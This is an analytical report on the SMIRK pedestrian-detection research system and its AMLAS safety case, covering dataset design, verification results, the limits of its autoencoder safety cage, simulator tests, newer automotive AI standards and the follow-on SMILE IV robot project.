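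The team added robustness requirements under which SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 m in any upright pose, regardless of their size or appearance. It does not have to recognise someone sitting or lying on the road.

Many of these requirements are adapted from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* by Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi (2020). The 93% figure is an example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), the University of York guidance that the SMIRK team followed for its safety case. Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK against the 93% target and showed that it is achievable, but they did not derive the target from an acceptable number of collisions.

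In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use stop-sign detection to show what such a derivation might involve. Developers would first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They would then consider how many signs a car passes, how many images it records of each one and how much distance it needs to stop. But Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

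### The six stages of the safety case

AMLAS divides the safety case for a machine-learning component into six stages. Each has a template for its part of the argument and a list of documents, data and results to produce. The 2021 version lists 34 of these "artifacts".

| Stage | What developers must show | Artifacts | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements apply to the component | 7 | The component must address both missed pedestrians and ghost braking |
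| 2. Safety requirements | That the component's requirements reflect those of the system | 4 | The team split "if and only if" into two requirements |
| 3. Data management | That the data are good enough to train and test the model | 9 | Each bounding box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger than necessary |
| 4. Model learning | That the model and its settings suit the task | 5 | A log explains the choice of YOLOv5s and the 0.448 threshold |
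| 5. Model verification | That the model meets its requirements on data kept out of development | 4 | Engineers from Infotiv tested the finished model |
| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold in the complete system | 5 | The team ran SMIRK through 38 types of simulated driving scenario |

The stages can be repeated. For example, tests during development revealed the autoencoder's trouble at close range, which led to the 10 m rule.

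The argument uses Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. The argument assumes that the earlier hazard analysis set the right requirements. If the workshop overlooked a hazard, the safety case could be complete under AMLAS and still omit it.

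For missed pedestrians, the argument leads to separate claims about performance and robustness, which the model tests must support. For ghost braking, the second stage relies on the safety cage and cites the comparison of monitors from SMILE II. That comparison did not include SMIRK's autoencoder, so the direct evidence has to come from the later stages, in which the team tested SMIRK with objects other than people.

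AI Sweden, which hosts the data, presents the argument and the 34 artifacts on its web page *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* as "proof that SMIRK's ML component has achieved its safety goals". This is too strong, because six of the artifacts are templates and six are the completed arguments. The other 22 include test results, but also descriptions and requirements that are not themselves evidence of safety.

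Borg and colleagues believe they were the first to apply all of AMLAS without the York researchers who wrote it, although those researchers gave the team a workshop. Paterson and colleagues welcomed the SMIRK study as independent evidence of the method's benefits and limitations. Their 2025 version of AMLAS has 36 artifacts and a revised deployment stage, which includes checking that the hardware and software match the developers' assumptions and monitoring the component throughout its life.

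### Synthetic data from eight human figures

The team generated all its images in Pro-SiVIC, which has a catalogue of human figures. The team used eight of them: three women and three men in different styles of clothing, a boy and a male construction worker. The catalogue had no girls or female construction workers.

Each figure appears in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of the 616, the figure crosses the road from the left or right at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. In the other 56, it walks or runs towards the car or away from it. The team also recorded 100 scenarios with a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road. The car stood still in every scenario. The data came to about 185 GB, including the labels, which the simulator generated automatically.

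The images varied little apart from the figures, so the team kept each figure and shape in only one of the three datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Training and tuning | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Tests by the developers | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
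| Verification | Tests by Infotiv | Woman in business clothes, boy, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Separating the figures this way prevented the model from scoring well by memorising them. It had to recognise a child after training on only three adults. But the road, the light and the simulator stayed the same, so the split could not test whether the model would cope with different surroundings.

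The team also included images without pedestrians in the development data, so that the model would learn what to ignore. These made up about 2% of the total, and most showed an empty road. Only 0.23% of the development images contained a cylinder, but the team found these essential for teaching the model to distinguish people from simple shapes.

### Inspections and independent testing

The project partners held two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data specification. Reviewers first read each document alone, each from an assigned point of view, and compared their findings in an online meeting two weeks later. The lead authors then corrected the documents, and the reviewers who had raised the problems checked the corrections. The requirements on pedestrians' size and appearance resulted from these inspections.

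The team also used the reviewers' separate findings to estimate how many problems they had missed, with a technique called capture-recapture. The less the findings overlap, the more problems the reviewers have probably missed. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. They have found 14 between them, so about six remain.

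AMLAS requires the model tests to be independent of development. The engineering firm Semcon led the model's development with support from RISE, while engineers from Infotiv, who had no part in that work, led the verification. This reduced the risk that developers would adjust the model to suit the tests. It was still not an external assessment, because Infotiv was a project partner and two of its engineers co-wrote the safety case. The inspectors also came from the partner organisations.

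### How the cage differs from the 2017 plan

SMIRK's cage differs from the original plan in ways that matter for what the project achieved, though Borg and colleagues do not compare the two in their paper. In 2017, Englund and colleagues had hoped that a simple, deterministic cage could meet the demanding safety requirement in place of the DNN, but SMIRK does not work this way.

The autoencoder is itself a trained neural network, so engineers cannot check its anomaly score by conventional methods. The pedestrian detector's bounding box also determines how the autoencoder's input is cropped, so retraining the detector could change that input. SMILE II had found a similar difficulty with monitors that rely on a DNN's output.

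The cage also protects against only one of the two hazards, because SMIRK consults it only after the detector has reported a pedestrian:

| Object ahead | Detector's result | Cage's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Accepts | SMIRK brakes correctly |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Rejects | Missed pedestrian |
| Pedestrian | No pedestrian | Not used | Missed pedestrian |
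| Other object | Pedestrian | Accepts | Ghost braking |
| Other object | Pedestrian | Rejects | SMIRK correctly does not brake |

The cage can prevent ghost braking, but it cannot correct a missed pedestrian, and if it wrongly rejects a correct detection, it causes a miss. The system still depends on the DNN to find pedestrians, so most of the numerical targets apply to the DNN. The safety case therefore does not demonstrate the ASIL decomposition that was the programme's long-term goal.

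When the cage rejects an object, SMIRK's safe action is to leave control with the driver. This is reasonable for a driver-assistance system, since an attentive driver can brake for a pedestrian but can hardly counteract sudden full braking. A self-driving car has no driver to fall back on, so it would still need the automatic safe action envisaged in the 2017 plan.

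## What the SMIRK tests showed, and what followed

Engineers from Infotiv tested the finished pedestrian detector on 208,884 images that nobody had used to develop it. A pedestrian appeared in 202,712 of them. They compared the detector alone with the detector followed by the autoencoder, the part of the safety cage that rejects unfamiliar objects. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their detailed results leave two of the requirements in doubt.

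| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed detections within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first row understate SMIRK's accuracy because they include images without a pedestrian. In images with a pedestrian, the detector alone found 99.9% of pedestrians, and the detector with the cage found 98.0%. SMIRK also met the two remaining targets. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the slowest image in the simulator tests took 51.6 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

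### False detections and ghost braking

The detector alone exceeded the limit for false detections, with 330 in 158,066 images. The cage reduced the number to 23. Borg and colleagues describe the 330 as roughly equal numbers of pyramids and children, but their results for separate groups of images show that only 24 came from scenarios with pedestrians. The other 306 must have come from the cubes and pyramids, and the cage rejected all of them.

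The 306 false detections came from only about 700 images of shapes, so the detector often mistook a shape for a person. Its overall rate of false detections stayed low because shapes made up less than 0.5% of the images. With ten times as many shapes in the test, the rate would have been about 1.9% instead of 0.21%. The 0.21% rate is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a road with many other objects. The cage's result is more informative, though it comes from only 40 scenarios with two shapes. In the developers' own test, the cage also rejected every sphere and cone.

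Few of the 23 remaining false positives would have caused ghost braking, because 21 occurred in images of real pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. These counted as false because the detector's boxes overlapped too little with the correct ones. In one example, the overlap was 0.3, probably because a single pixel of the pedestrian lay well below the visible arm and made the correct box much larger.

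### The pedestrians the cage rejected

The cage raised missed detections within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. The original 165 all appear to be pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image. Most of the 2,762 added misses have a different cause, which is clearer when the results are split by human figure. The verification data contained only three figures, so all the results for men come from the construction worker.

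| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses with the cage | Added by the cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

Borg and colleagues examined the boy separately because he had the most misses. Nearly all of them occurred when he was more than 80 m away, where a child covers only a few pixels, and his results met the limits at closer range. The researchers did not report the same check for the construction worker.

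All the added misses were within 50 m. Each pedestrian figure went through the same scenarios, so the worker should account for about a third of the 92,028 images from pedestrian scenarios at that range. On this basis, SMIRK missed him in at least 8.3% of roughly 30,700 images. That is above the 7% limit, and SMIRK was supposed to recognise pedestrians within 50 m regardless of their appearance. Borg and colleagues did not report this estimate, which is inferred from their published totals.

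The worker's clothes are a likely cause. The autoencoder had learned to reconstruct three adults in casual or business clothing, so it may have treated work clothes as an anomaly. The developers' own test included no work clothes, and in that test the cage added only 20 misses within 50 m. The problem appeared only when Infotiv used new figures, which is a good reason to keep the verification data separate.

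The misses matter most at lower speeds. At a closing speed of 16 m/s, SMIRK's 4-second limit corresponds to 64 m. The cage added no misses at that distance, so SMIRK would normally have started braking before the worker came within 50 m. Below 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), SMIRK makes its first check when the worker is already within 50 m.

The other requirement in doubt is the one on sequences. As written, it allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but Borg and colleagues compared their results with a limit of 3%. The journal version contains the same two limits and does not explain the difference. The detector alone met both limits. With the cage, 3,499 of 152,090 sequences (2.3%) had more than one miss, so SMIRK met only the 3% limit.

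### Driving tests in the simulator

The team then tested the complete system in Pro-SiVIC, with a moving car. For pedestrians, the chosen starting positions, distances, figures, speeds and angles gave 2,430 combinations. The team reduced these to 25 scenarios with pairwise testing, which selects cases so that every pair of values occurs together at least once. The same method reduced 324 combinations for shapes to 13 scenarios.

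SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, each time as soon as the radar reported a time to collision below 4 seconds. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman started only 15 m away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before hitting her. In the other, a different woman ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting her.

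The second collision is hard to explain by distance alone. A car that slowed by 8 m/s every second from the start of that scenario would have hit her at about 3 or 4 m/s. So the brakes must have taken effect very late, but Borg and colleagues do not explain why. The scenario still counted as a pass because the test only required SMIRK to start braking.

SMIRK did not brake for any of the 13 shapes. The team also repeated all 38 scenarios, randomly changing the numerical values by up to 10%, and reported that SMIRK passed these too.

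These tests provide evidence that the parts work together, but they are too few to establish a low failure rate. Four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios used the construction worker. SMIRK braked in all four, but that doesn't rule out a substantial risk of failure. In several scenarios, the recorded starting speed was also outside the planned range. One car started at 3.73 m/s instead of the planned 15 to 20 m/s, so the tests may not have covered every planned pair of values.

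### How far the evidence goes

Borg and colleagues argue that they showed how to provide "sufficient evidence that ML in SMIRK is safe given its ODD". They limit this claim to the ODD and make none about real roads. Even within the ODD, the results for the construction worker and the image sequences do not fully support the claim.

The simulated data is another limitation. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes hardly varied, and they contained only what the team had put there. A real camera would record signs, animals, shadows and many other things that a detector must learn to ignore. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how developers using a simulator should specify such negative examples.

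The radar was also simplified, with the same signature for every pedestrian and the signature of a simple sphere for every shape. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests. They had found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators, so they recommended moving SMIRK to other simulators and comparing simulation with tests in the physical world. SAFER had listed miniature vehicles among the project's ambitions, but the SMIRK paper reports only simulator tests.

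A production system would need other changes. The team wrote SMIRK in Python to use existing machine-learning libraries, but considers the language a poor choice for safety-critical software. The team also assumed, but did not demonstrate, that the surrounding development process met ISO 26262.

Some of the lessons concern building a safety case. Team members took a long time to agree on what the test measures meant, because it seemed strange that a detected pedestrian could count as a false detection. They also had to decide how to choose the best version of the detector. YOLOv5 normally gives 90% of the weight to a measure that rewards very precise boxes. The team instead used only the measure based on an overlap of 0.5, which is easier to explain to a safety assessor.

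Liability was also an obstacle, because the industrial partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might make them responsible for SMIRK. To keep the project going, the team added disclaimers and removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the study, because safety assessors normally want to know who did each piece of work and whether the people who checked it were independent. Open safety cases for real cars are likely to be rare if companies hesitate to sign one for a simulated car.

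### Outside assessment and reuse

No certification body or other outside safety assessor is known to have examined SMIRK. The main external check was peer review by the journal that published the safety case. Reviewers can judge whether an argument is clear and plausible, but they do not normally rerun the tests or inspect every piece of evidence. Borg and colleagues also presented the safety case in September 2023 at RE, a conference on requirements engineering.

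The team assessed SMIRK against broader criteria while it was still in development. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), Borg, Bronson and colleagues applied a checklist published in 2020 by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed. The checklist covers seven subjects: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, effects on society and the environment, and accountability.

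The researchers imagined a supplier, "Company X", that was developing SMIRK for a carmaker. They considered four versions, from the simulated prototype to a future system that would retrain itself every night in each car. Two students drafted the answers, two RISE researchers revised them, and engineers from Infotiv reviewed the result.

Most of the checklist applied to driver assistance. The researchers set aside questions about social interaction with users, because a braking system has none, and questions about wider effects on society, because a supplier cannot answer them alone. They concluded that SMIRK could meet the criteria and that safety and security certification would cover much of the work. They recommended separate versions of the checklist for different stages of development, adaptations for individual industries, and fewer overlapping questions.

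The assessment was not independent, and many of the answers describe hypothetical measures. In these answers, Company X trained its staff in fairness, hired external auditors and consulted groups representing older people and wheelchair users, but none of the real SMIRK's simulated figures used a wheelchair. The study therefore shows what a trustworthy version of SMIRK might require, but does not establish that SMIRK was trustworthy.

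The team later assessed fairness by comparing its data with Swedish accident statistics. Men made up 50% of the SMIRK data and 57% of pedestrian deaths, while women made up 37.5% of the data and 31% of deaths. But a balance between men and women in the data did not ensure that the cage would work equally well for both. The higher miss rate for men was probably due more to one figure's clothes than to gender, which suggests that developers should also test for differences in clothing and other aspects of appearance.

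There is little evidence that others have reused SMIRK. Borg and colleagues hoped that others would use it to compare testing methods, study attacks on machine learning, or find out how much of a safety case developers must redo when they extend the ODD. In the code repository, RISE lists SODA, AIQ Meta-Testbed and VALU3S as related research projects besides SMILE III, but does not say what each project did with the system. As of 2026, there is no known study in which an unconnected team repeated the tests or extended the safety case.

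### New standards for AI in vehicles

The standards have changed since SMIRK was built. The team worked from ISO/PAS 21448:2019, a preliminary version of the SOTIF standard. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) dates the full standard to 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, to 2024. SMIRK's safety case has no known update for either one.

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how developers can continue to apply ISO 26262 to the conventional parts of a system and use ISO/PAS 8800 for the AI system and its models. Developers base the AI system's safety requirements on the functions it must perform, the safety requirements assigned to it, the range of possible inputs and an analysis of how it could fail. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based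 Automation Features* (2026) says they should also use weaknesses discovered in operation.

Developers now have more guidance than the SMIRK team had. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through an object detector for a car, a function close to SMIRK's. However, the new standard, ISO/PAS 8800, does not specify how well a detector must perform. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that developers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. The SMIRK team had not done this for its 93% target.

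*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS does not fully address systems that continue to learn in use, and that few tools exist to automate the work. With so few tools, a safety case with 34 artifacts could be a considerable burden each time developers retrain a model.

The idea behind the safety cage remains current. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a run-time monitor that checks an AI component against formal specifications and triggers a safe state if the component violates them. Like the original SMILE plan, it relies on a monitor that engineers can verify under ISO 26262. SMIRK's autoencoder would be harder to verify that way.

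### SMILE IV and small robots

In the fourth project, RISE and its partners set out to adapt the earlier safety methods to transport robots in factories and delivery robots in public spaces. These robots usually move more slowly than cars, but they work close to people who may not expect them.

According to Vinnova, the project also planned to detect anomalies in time series, or measurements taken over time. This would be a substantial change, because SMIRK's autoencoder judged each image separately. A monitor that follows a sequence could rely on real people not appearing in one image and vanishing in the next. The partners also planned to combine simulated and real data, which would address one of SMIRK's main weaknesses.

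RISE and its partners were due to finish on 30 November 2026, with two industrial PhD students taking part. The public project pages list no results, so readers cannot yet judge whether the methods worked on robots.

*Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (Brorsson, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the difficulties. It describes three robots that carried mufflers to an assembly line in a Volvo truck factory, with help from cameras in the building. One of the researchers, Thanh Bui of RISE, had also worked on SMIRK's safety case. The study covers the same use case as SMILE IV, but the project pages do not list it among the project's results.

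The robots stopped or slowed when something blocked their path, and they did not steer around obstacles. Two months after the field test, researchers interviewed four operators and four truck drivers who had worked near the robots. The interviews indicated that safety was unsatisfactory. The drivers found the robots hard to see and were unsure what they would do next, while the operators generally felt safe but doubted that the robots would detect forklifts. Eight people in one factory cannot represent the industry, but their answers point to risks that a test of image recognition would miss.

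Brorsson and colleagues also encountered problems familiar from the earlier SMILE projects. They argue that robots need run-time monitors because no dataset can cover every situation, and that developers should use what the monitors find to improve the models. But each new model could lose abilities that its predecessor had demonstrated, so developers would have to repeat costly tests before every release. They also report that safety targets for individual deep-learning components remain difficult to derive, even with AMLAS and the newer guidelines.
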